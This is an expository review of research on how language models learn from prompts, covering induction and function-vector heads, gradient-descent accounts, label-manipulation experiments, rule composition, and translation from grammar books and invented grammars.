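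In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads reduced it a lot, and the difference grew with model size. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much a model's predictions improve from the 50th token to the 500th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to measure. Induction heads help a model predict a long text, where names and phrases recur, while function-vector heads help it answer a new question by following the pattern of ten worked examples.

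Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt never observed a function-vector head becoming an induction head. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

Instructions and demonstrations seem to use partly different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, adding one of these vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20% to above 50%. The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in models with 3 billion weights, and four in models with 8 billion. Even four is more than chance would produce, since two random sets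 of 20 from about a thousand heads would usually share none or one.

Adding both an instruction vector and an example vector usually worked better than adding one, which may help explain why instructions and examples often work better together than alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger signal. Instruction vectors worked much better in instruction-tuned models, and a vector from a tuned model could also steer the untuned version. The untuned model can apparently carry out the later steps of the task but is worse at triggering them from an instruction.

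### Does the model run gradient descent?

One explanation proposed in 2022 for how a model turns examples into a rule is that it trains a small model inside its own activations by gradient descent, the same method developers use to train the large one. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave the simplest version, for linear regression.

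Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to predict $y$ for a new input $x$ with a linear rule $y = Wx$. Start from $W = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with a step size of $\eta$. The rule becomes

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i^\top, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad Wx = \sum_{i=1}^N \Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\,y_i\Big)\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

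Without the softmax, an attention head outputs $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$. If the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the query is the new input $x$ and the values are the outputs $y_i$ times $\eta/N$, the head computes the same sum. One such layer therefore performs one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can perform several.

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.4. The key-query products are 3 and 6 and the values are 0.4 and 0.8, so the output is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, which is correct for a rule that doubles its input. But the step size is part of the fixed weights, and it suits inputs of about this size. With the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same head predicts 24 for the same input, although the rule has not changed.

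When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on regression problems, it learned this construction, apart from a rescaling of its weights. It also failed in the same way as gradient descent when inputs were larger than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and gradient descent matched them only when the researchers added a correction for the curvature of the error. When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to merge each pair, and the second took the gradient step. This merging resembles what the first head in an induction circuit does.

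Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can also compute ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients, by updating the solution one example at a time. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs. Its predictions matched ordinary least squares closely and a single gradient step much less well. The model could still be using gradient descent, because enough steps starting from zero also lead to the least-squares answer. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster, second-order method, which takes the curvature of the error into account. The correction that von Oswald and colleagues needed also deals with curvature, so the two positions are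 more similar than they sound.

### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to pretrained language models. If one again drops the softmax, the tokens of the demonstrations contribute

$$\Delta W\, q = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q$$

to a head's output, as if someone had added the matrix $\Delta W$ to the head's existing weights. Gradient descent also changes a linear layer by adding products of two vectors. But in gradient descent one of those vectors measures the layer's error, and nothing in this algebra makes $v_i$ an error. In the regression construction it is one, because von Oswald and colleagues chose the weights to make it so.

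The experiments by Dai and colleagues are suggestive at best. They compared demonstrations with a restricted kind of fine-tuning on the same examples, in models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. On average, demonstrations fixed more than 85% of the mistakes that fine-tuning fixed. On one set of film reviews, the figure for the smaller model was 92%, but with demonstrations that model classified 93% of all the reviews correctly, so a large overlap was likely however the two methods work. They also compared the methods more directly, by measuring how each changed the attention outputs. The average cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction and random changes scored about 0.

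Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the regression results show what a transformer can do, not what language models actually do. The regression models were trained only on input-output pairs from a single family of tasks, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The construction also divides by the number of demonstrations, which varies between prompts while the weights stay fixed. It also needs key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and LLaMA's are much less sparse. The sparsity objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating the token vectors and the matrices together would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

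Their behavioural evidence is more persuasive. A gradient step on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so the order of the examples makes no difference. When the researchers gave LLaMA eight news stories as demonstrations, its predictions depended on the order, and more so than when they fine-tuned it on the same stories one at a time. Fine-tuning and demonstrations also changed the model's ten most probable next tokens differently. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA classified 42% of the news stories correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%.

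Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might contain a smaller model, and they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that demonstrations work like ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against the possibility that some layers do something like a gradient step for some tasks.

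### A change of weights that never happens

Dherin and colleagues proved a result that holds whatever algorithm the model uses. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a query token $x$ when the context is absent, and let $\Delta A$ be the change that the context makes to it. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so with the context it computes $W(A(x)+\Delta A)$. The theorem concerns a changed matrix that would give the same result without the context:

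$$(W+\Delta W)\,A(x) = W\,(A(x)+\Delta A)$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\,A(x) = W\Delta A$. Many matrices satisfy this, but only one has the smallest sum of squared entries. Each row of $\Delta W$ must have a fixed product with $A(x)$, and the shortest vector with that product points along $A(x)$. Putting the rows together gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\Delta A)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

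provided that $A(x)$ is not zero. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one, the simplest kind of change a matrix can undergo. To check the formula, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta A=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the layer computes $W(1,1)^\top = (1,2)^\top$. Without it, the result would be $(1,0)^\top$. Since $W\Delta A = (0,2)^\top$ and $\|A(x)\|^2 = 1$,

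$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the result with the context.

The equivalent weight change depends on the query. Suppose another token has $A(x') = (0,1)^\top$ and the context again adds $(0,1)^\top$. The correct result is now $W(0,2)^\top = (0,4)^\top$, but the matrix from the first query gives $(0,2)^\top$, as if there were no context. The second query needs a different change, whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the bottom right corner. One fixed change can therefore only approximate what a context does across many queries, and making it permanent would mean altering the weights. Without the context, $\Delta A$ is zero, and so is $\Delta W$. The model computes the ordinary attention output and never computes $\Delta W$. The theorem describes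 a different calculation that would have given the same answer.

In a real transformer, the attention output is also added directly to the layer's output. The equivalence then also requires adding $\Delta A$ to a later bias (a constant vector that a layer adds to its output). Dherin and colleagues checked the full formula in a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

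They also show that, as tokens arrive one by one, the sequence of equivalent changes can be written as gradient descent. In a June 2026 revision of the paper, they acknowledge that this follows algebraically from adding changes together, so any such sequence could be written that way. A more informative result comes from an experiment in which the equivalent changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples. But the transformer in that experiment was trained on linear regression, so the objection from Shen and colleagues applies to it too.

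### Rivals and different descriptions

The theorem holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, which will not learn anything useful from a prompt. It is therefore compatible with every mechanism described above and can't be evidence for one over another. For example, it is compatible with function vectors because the heads that carry them contribute to $\Delta A$, and adding $\Delta A$ to a bias is much like inserting a task vector.

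Bayesian prediction specifies which answer is best given the training data, but not how the model computes it. Akyürek and colleagues found that their larger regression models approached the Bayesian answer. A model could reach that answer, or come close to it, by using least squares, ridge regression or repeated gradient steps.

Two accounts conflict when they predict different results for the same experiment. If the model were doing gradient descent on a batch, the order of demonstrations wouldn't matter, but in LLaMA it does. Removing induction heads should ruin few-shot learning if they drive it, but it did not in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Of the proposed carriers of the task in pretrained models, function-vector heads have the best evidence so far. But Hendel and colleagues could not explain how a model computes a task vector from its demonstrations, and the regression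 experiments show how only for models trained on regression.

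## Does the model learn a new task or recognise one it already knows?

A function vector for antonyms could come from a task the model learned from the prompt or from one it learned during pretraining. To distinguish these, researchers change the demonstrations and check whether the model's answers change with them.

### Random labels

Early evidence suggested that models recognise tasks they already know. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and question answering. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either correct or random labels. Demonstrations with correct labels generally did much better than no demonstrations. Switching to random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points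 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice ones.

Demonstrations helped even when all their labels were wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement that correct demonstrations had produced. The exception was GPT-J on classification tasks, where performance fell by nearly 10%. The inputs mattered more than the labels. When the researchers replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, performance dropped by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried.

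Random labels contain no information about which input goes with which output, so the models must have known that from pretraining. But most of the tasks were of familiar kinds, and a model that can already tell a good review from a bad one has little to gain from correct labels. Because the models didn't need correct labels for these tasks, the experiment can't show whether they would have used them on an unfamiliar task.

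MetaICL, which had extra training in learning from demonstrations, lost the least from random labels, at most 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encouraged the model to ignore how inputs and labels were paired and rely on simpler features, such as the format.

### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested whether models follow the labels in their demonstrations by reversing them, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". They used tasks with two possible answers and scored the replies against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, which means it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. Smaller models hardly changed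 their answers.

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, but their argument is partly circular. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance, and they class it as small because it behaved like the small models. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002.

Reversed labels also test two things at once, since the model has to learn the new pairing and overcome the old one. Arbitrary labels remove the second difficulty. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored around chance with 8 and 62 billion weights, and well above chance with 540 billion. Instruction tuning made models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow reversed ones.

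Pan and colleagues tested random and arbitrary labels on 16 datasets, with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They reassigned the arbitrary symbols for every prompt, because even "0" was slightly associated with "negative". With random labels, where only recognition can help, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models and the number of demonstrations grew. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, already scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones kept improving. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched the accuracy they reached with ordinary labels.

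The largest GPT-3 therefore learned arbitrary labels in one study but could not follow reversed labels in the other. The studies used different datasets and prompts, but the most likely explanation is that existing associations are hard to override. A model that fails the reversal test may still be able to learn from labels.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, give a theoretical reason why model size matters. In their analysis, larger models are more easily distracted by noise in the prompt than smaller ones. That sensitivity could help a large model pick up a new label, but it could also make the model easier to mislead. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, take a middle position, that models do learn label relationships from the prompt but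 not in the way conventional learning does.

Even when the labels are arbitrary, most of the task is not new to the model. For example, a model that learns to label bad reviews "foo" has learned a new name for a category it already had.

### The theoretical case for recognition

Wies and colleagues worked out when recognition is enough. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, that the prompt's task is one of them, and that consecutive demonstrations are roughly independent. They also assume that the tasks are distinguishable and that none is too rare. Each demonstration then shifts the odds between the right task and a rival, as each flip did between the two coins. They went further than Xie and colleagues by proving that a moderate number of demonstrations is enough to come close to the best possible accuracy, even after imperfect pretraining.

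An example with invented numbers shows why random labels do so little harm. Suppose a film review is ten times as likely under the sentiment task as under a rival task. The sentiment task gives the right label a probability of 0.9, while the rival gives each label 0.5. A correctly labelled review then multiplies the sentiment task's odds by 10 × 0.9/0.5 = 18. The review itself is such strong evidence that a wrongly labelled one still multiplies them by 10 × 0.1/0.5 = 2, so the sentiment task would be far ahead even after sixteen wrong labels in a row.

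The same theory can explain how a model could follow reversed labels without learning anything new. Suppose pretraining also contained a reversed sentiment task, a million times rarer than the ordinary one. The reviews are equally likely under both tasks, but each reversed label multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so seven of them are enough to make it the more likely task.

This flexibility makes the recognition theory hard to refute by changing labels. But the proof isn't evidence that real models only recognise tasks, because it assumes that the task was in the pretraining mixture. Wang and colleagues pretrained models on several tasks, then gave them an unfamiliar one. The models tended to apply whichever function from pretraining gave a low error on the new task.

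### New tasks from known parts

A model might also combine tasks it knows into a new one. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested this with LLaMA 2 models on customer reviews, film reviews and news stories. In one version of the test, they replaced each label with an arbitrary word. The model with 70 billion weights scored near chance with a few demonstrations, but its score rose above 80% as they added more. On two of the three datasets, it eventually scored as well as it did with ordinary labels. Such a task almost certainly never occurred in pretraining, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that a model can only select from tasks it learned there.

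In the other version, Li and colleagues kept the labels and scrambled the inputs with a fixed function, which might turn "cold movie" into "lorem ipsum". They argue that a general learning algorithm should do equally well on both versions. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored around 50% after training on the same demonstrations, compared with 41% for guessing. LLaMA 2 scored at or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as its context could hold.

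This result is good evidence against an algorithm that ignores what words mean. It is weaker evidence against learning in general, because a learner that relies on its knowledge of a language would also struggle with gibberish. The comparison is also not very demanding, since logistic regression beat guessing by only about nine points.

Li and colleagues explain the success with arbitrary labels as a series of familiar steps. The model first decides whether a review is positive or negative, then converts that answer into the arbitrary word, such as "bar" for "negative". It can only get that pairing from the prompt. They tested this second step alone by showing the model pairs of words and asking only about pairs it had been shown. The model scored about 93% on datasets with few classes and 60% on one with many more. So even a task made of familiar parts requires some learning from the prompt,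 and the model doesn't always succeed.

### A formal definition and a hundred demonstrations

Extra demonstrations should help a model more when it is learning a new task than when it is recognising one it already knows. A few reviews are enough to identify a sentiment task, and Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight demonstrations. An unfamiliar rule should take more. This is one reason for many-shot prompting, which uses far more demonstrations than the handful usual in earlier work. According to de Wynter, *Many-shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding demonstrations improved performance on problems both in and outside natural language, although its main results came from a single model.

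de Wynter's own study starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard definition in learning theory. Let $c$ be an unknown rule that assigns each input a label of 0 or 1, and let $f$ be a learner that has received some labelled examples. It has learned $c$ if, for a new dataset $E$ from any distribution over the same inputs,

$$\Pr[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon]\ge 1-\delta$$

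The error is the share of inputs that $f$ labels wrongly, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are tolerances below one half. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner works, so $f$ can be a fixed model together with its prompt. Experiments can then test how well it satisfies the condition.

Wies and colleagues also use PAC learning, but they draw the test inputs from the same distribution as the demonstrations. De Wynter requires low error on other distributions too. A model could meet Wies and colleagues' standard but fail de Wynter's, so the same behaviour can count as learning under one and not the other.

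The experiments covered GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with 1.89 million predictions for each model. The nine tasks included deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, checking a route through a maze and calculating the balance in a vending machine. The data used as little natural language as possible, to keep the models from relying on what they knew about words. Prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations, with or without a description of the task. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%.

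Adding demonstrations improved accuracy with every prompting style and narrowed the differences between models and between prompts. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations. On a maze-completion task, prompts containing only demonstrations averaged 9% accuracy with two demonstrations and 77% with a hundred. Part of that increase came from fewer formatting errors, which the study counted as wrong answers and which were common when the prompt had few demonstrations and no description.

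Accuracy varied a lot between tasks that look similar. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 61% for deciding whether one string was the reverse of another, where guessing gives about 50%. The best average was 16% for the vending-machine balance task, which required a number instead of a yes or no, and more demonstrations hardly helped.

Conventional methods sometimes did better than the language models. A small neural network scored 95% on counting zeros, against a best average of 80% for the language models. However, the conventional methods could train on 2,000 examples, twenty times as many as the longest prompts contained, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learns more from the same data.

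When de Wynter replaced the words of the instruction with random ones, accuracy started low but came close to that of normal prompts with more demonstrations, so the models must have been getting the task from the demonstrations. A test on GPT-4o complicates this conclusion, because the model's average accuracy was as good or better when every demonstration had a negative label. Those demonstrations included no positive cases, so the model can't have learned from a contrast between the two labels.

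De Wynter tested robustness by making the test inputs increasingly different from the demonstrations. Accuracy fell with every ordinary prompting style, though only slightly on average. It fell about three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for intermediate steps, as with demonstrations alone. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is not robust, because the model picks up statistical regularities of the prompt along with the rule. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes a similar problem. If many correct demonstrations share a surface pattern, a model may treat the pattern as part of the rule and apply it to inputs where it doesn't belong.

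The study tested four models from 2023 and 2024. None were reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps by default. De Wynter expects reasoning models to score higher but to remain brittle and uneven across tasks.

### Patterns made of random tokens

Niu et al. built tasks from random tokens, so the models had almost certainly not seen the same sequences in training. In the simplest task, the model reads a random sequence, some filler and then the start of the sequence again, and has to give the next token. In the open Pythia family, every model with at least 410 million weights got 93% or more right, which memorised training sequences can't explain.

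Niu et al. found that accuracy fell when the pattern contained rarer tokens. Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads as following an exact copying rule, which would work equally well for any tokens. In Pythia-12B, the correlation between accuracy and Niu et al.'s measure of rarity was −0.76. They estimated rarity from each token's position in the model's vocabulary, a rough measure based on the tendency of common tokens to enter the vocabulary first. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed.

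Another task was to copy the word at a certain position in a list of four, with only demonstrations to show which position. Pythia-12B got 78% right for the first word and 90% for the last, but only 22% for the second and 30% for the third, where random guessing would give 25%. The newer LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion weights, got 40% and 34% for the two middle positions. A person could state the rule in a few words, so these failures count strongly against the idea that the models work out an explicit rule and apply it.

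The random tokens make the content of these tasks new, but the operations are more familiar because ordinary text is full of repetition. The copying result therefore shows that a model can apply a familiar operation to new material, but not that it can learn an operation from the prompt.

### Copying an example or combining rules

In most of these experiments, a model could reach the correct answer in more than one way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which two ways of using the prompt give different answers. This prompt is of the same kind:

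```
old blick = blick-ta
new fosp = fosp-rin
here drem = drem-ul
there vant = vant-osh
old here gisk = gisk-ta-ul
old there prun = prun-ta-osh
new here lodd = lodd-rin-ul
new there sarp =
```

The first four lines give an ending for each property, and the next three combine them. The model has to complete the last line, which uses the one combination not shown. A model that combines the endings for "new" and "there" will write "sarp-rin-osh", while one that copies the endings from the nearest example, "new here lodd", will write "sarp-rin-ul". Yang and colleagues generated new words and endings for every prompt, so no model could have stored the answers.

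Of the 17 models tested, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability of the copied and correct answers, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B gave the copied answer 80% and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%. When given no options to choose from, the best performer, Qwen3-8B, wrote the correct form on 93% of prompts.

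To find which part of the prompt determined the answer, the researchers stopped the model from attending to particular words at the position where it answers. In the example above, they would block either the "-ul" in the nearest example or the word "there" in the question. Blocking the nearest example's ending made Pythia-2.8B prefer the correct answer, while blocking the requested property made Qwen3-8B prefer the copied one. This is much better evidence of how a model uses its prompt than accuracy alone, because it shows which words the answer depends on.

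Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining, using saved versions of the model. They dated most abilities to the point in training when a fitted curve crossed a chosen threshold.

| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies the new word in over 85% of answers | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for a first property 70% of the time | 76 billion |
| Writes half of the combinations already shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
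| Gives the right ending for a second property 70% of the time | 338 billion |
| The question affects the answer more than the nearest example does | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance (25%) | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination unaided on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

For a long stretch of training, then, the model could do each part of the task and its answers depended mainly on the question, but it couldn't reliably combine the parts. An accuracy test would have shown no progress until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of prompts. The model's ability to pick the right answer from four options also poorly predicted whether it could write that answer.

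These changes don't always happen in this order. In a version of the task with short codes instead of made-up words, OLMo-2-7B could produce the missing combination after about 131 billion tokens of training, long before it reliably wrote the combinations it had been shown. Of 16 other training runs, only four clearly learned to combine the endings, and two of those met every criterion for the same order.

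Further training could change how a model used its prompt, but the benefits were narrow. The researchers continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on text, 3% of which defined endings and then asked about them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share had fallen from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts. Training on ordinary passages that defined a term and used it later had no such effect. Similar training raised larger models' success on the endings task to nearly 100% but did not improve their overall performance on other tests of combining rules.

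A different set of exercises, which defined a label or rule and then asked a question about it, improved SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with arbitrary labels by 17.6 points on one dataset and 3.7 on another. The exercises did not change its performance on the endings task. A model can therefore get better at learning labels from a prompt without getting better at combining rules given in a prompt, so success in a label experiment is weak evidence that it can learn other kinds of task.

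## Can a written explanation teach a task without worked examples?

A model given a written instruction may score well without using it. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested for this by giving models the wrong instructions.

### Right answers to the wrong question

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment). A proper instruction was "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the second sentence. Misleading instructions described a different task, such as judging whether the text was grammatical or came from the sports news. Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as one about boiling bonito flakes.

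Most models in the study were trained further on examples with each prompt, which changed their weights, but GPT-3 and the T0 models stayed fixed. GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations, did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant prompts. The T0 models, which had already been instruction-tuned, were given no demonstrations. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only model in the study whose scores clearly separated proper instructions from every other kind. But it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

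Task recognition is a likely explanation. Two sentences and a yes-or-no question look like an entailment problem however the question is worded, much as film reviews made the task recognizable even with random labels.

The results for T0++ suggest that broader instruction tuning makes a model more sensitive to the wording of an instruction. De Wynter's tests, which replaced the instruction with random words, also suggest that wording matters, at least when there were few demonstrations. Better evidence has to come from tasks that a model can't do without reading the instruction. A sample task in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes two invented languages with the same verb roots and tense endings. The ending "-qw" marks the past in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copies a verb unchanged gets the tense wrong. Translation into a real but little-known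 language is a similar test on a much larger scale.

### A language from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that is almost absent from the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark around it called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives some or all of a roughly 500-page grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences, and must then translate new sentences. The set contains 375 sentence pairs, according to *Cartridges* (2025).

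The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which compares short strings of characters in the output with those in a reference translation:

$$\text{chrF} = 100\cdot\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

Here $P$ is the share of the output's strings that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's strings that also occur in the output. A word with the right stem and the wrong ending gets partial credit. A variant, chrF++, also compares single words and word pairs, which makes it more sensitive to word order.

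To provide a human comparison, Garrett Tanzer learned Kalamang from the same materials. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated over several weeks, consulting the paired sentences and the internet. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that he scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang, against 45.8 for the 2023 models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context could hold the whole book, later scored 59.1.

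Accounts of this result conflict. Shaw and colleagues call it better than human, NLP News calls it close to human level, and Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models failed to match the human. For translation into Kalamang, the model scored about two points higher than the human. But when Shaw and colleagues ran the benchmark on GPT-4.1, the scores had standard deviations of about three points, so a tie is a fairer description. These figures don't settle the comparison for translation into English.

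The human score is also an unreliable basis for comparison. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that the test sets contained only 50 short, easy sentences each, and that the human may have learned from the test sentences as he went along. In the Gemini evaluation, he rated the model's translations and his own, although he was not fluent in Kalamang.

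### Sentences or explanations?

A grammar book contains many translated examples, so success with the whole book doesn't show that a model learned from the explanations. Aycock and colleagues split the book into explanatory prose and a set of example sentences and word pairs, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores below are chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
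|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book's examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations roughly doubled the scores, but a bare word list about a ninth as long did better in both directions. Some of the explanations' benefit may also have come from the Kalamang words they quoted.

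In translation into Kalamang, the whole book still beat the examples by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across their prompts, scores rose with the share of words in the test sentences that also appeared in the prompt, and the whole book did no better than its vocabulary would predict. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when they laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses. In translation from English into Guarani, a South American language that was probably in the model's training data, the whole grammar book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

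GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern on Kalamang. It scored 56.7 on chrF with paired sentences and 58.2 with both the sentences and the grammar, a difference within the margin of error.

When a model learns little from a grammar book's explanations, the book may be part of the reason. Linguists write reference grammars to describe a language to other linguists, not to teach people to speak it. Shaw and colleagues tested how well a person could translate using such a book. They chose Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people in and around Nigeria. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar, including its paired example sentences. He scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with only the dictionary and the paired sentences. Native speakers rarely preferred any of these translations to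 one by another native speaker.

One linguist is a small sample, and translation software already covers Kanuri. Still, if a trained person benefits so little from a reference grammar, a model's failure to benefit more is weak evidence that it can't follow explanations in general.

The task and the form of the explanation also matter. Aycock and colleagues replaced the prose with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order, and kept the example sentences. Compared with the examples alone, adding the list improved accuracy by up to three points on a test of telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, but it did not consistently improve translation.

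Constructed languages allow a cleaner test because the experimenter decides what the description contains. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used cryptographic methods to generate languages from Latin and French, then gave language models explanations of the grammar. The models showed a measurable ability to learn from these explanations, but this ability weakened as the grammar became more complex.

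### Invented grammars without examples

Petty and colleagues included no translated sentences in their prompts. They generated pairs of invented languages, each pair defined by a synchronous context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence in both languages at once. All the vocabulary was new. The prompt contained the rules, an explanation of how to read them and one sentence to translate.

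A grammar of this kind can be tiny:

```
1.  S → ⟨ N wug S ,  N S tol ⟩
2.  S → ⟨ N pim ,  N gar ⟩
3.  N → ⟨ dax ,  mip ⟩
```

S stands for a sentence and N for a name. Each rule replaces the symbol before the arrow with the first item in brackets in language A, and with the second item in language B. Someone who wants to translate "dax wug dax pim" can look for the rules that produce it and apply them to both languages:

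| Rule applied | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | S |
| 1 | N wug S | N S tol |
| 2 | N wug N pim | N N gar tol |
| 3, twice | dax wug dax pim | mip mip gar tol |

The translation is "mip mip gar tol". Replacing each word in turn would give "mip tol mip gar", which is wrong because rule 1 puts "tol" at the end in language B. If the second half of rule 1 were "tol S N", the answer would be "tol mip gar mip". The correct output therefore depends on the description, whereas a misleading prompt doesn't change the correct answer to an entailment question.

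Rule 1 can also apply inside itself. For example, "dax wug dax wug dax pim" becomes "mip mip mip gar tol tol", and the translator has to keep track of two unfinished clauses. Petty and colleagues lengthened their sentences by nesting clauses in a similar way.

They counted a translation as correct only if it matched the grammar's output exactly:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
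| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 117 | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% |

Across all grammar sizes, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95% on sentences of around 5 words to 73% on those of around 36, though the exact rate of decline is uncertain. In a separate experiment with the same change of word order and a grammar of 8,026 rules, GPT-5 scored only 21%.

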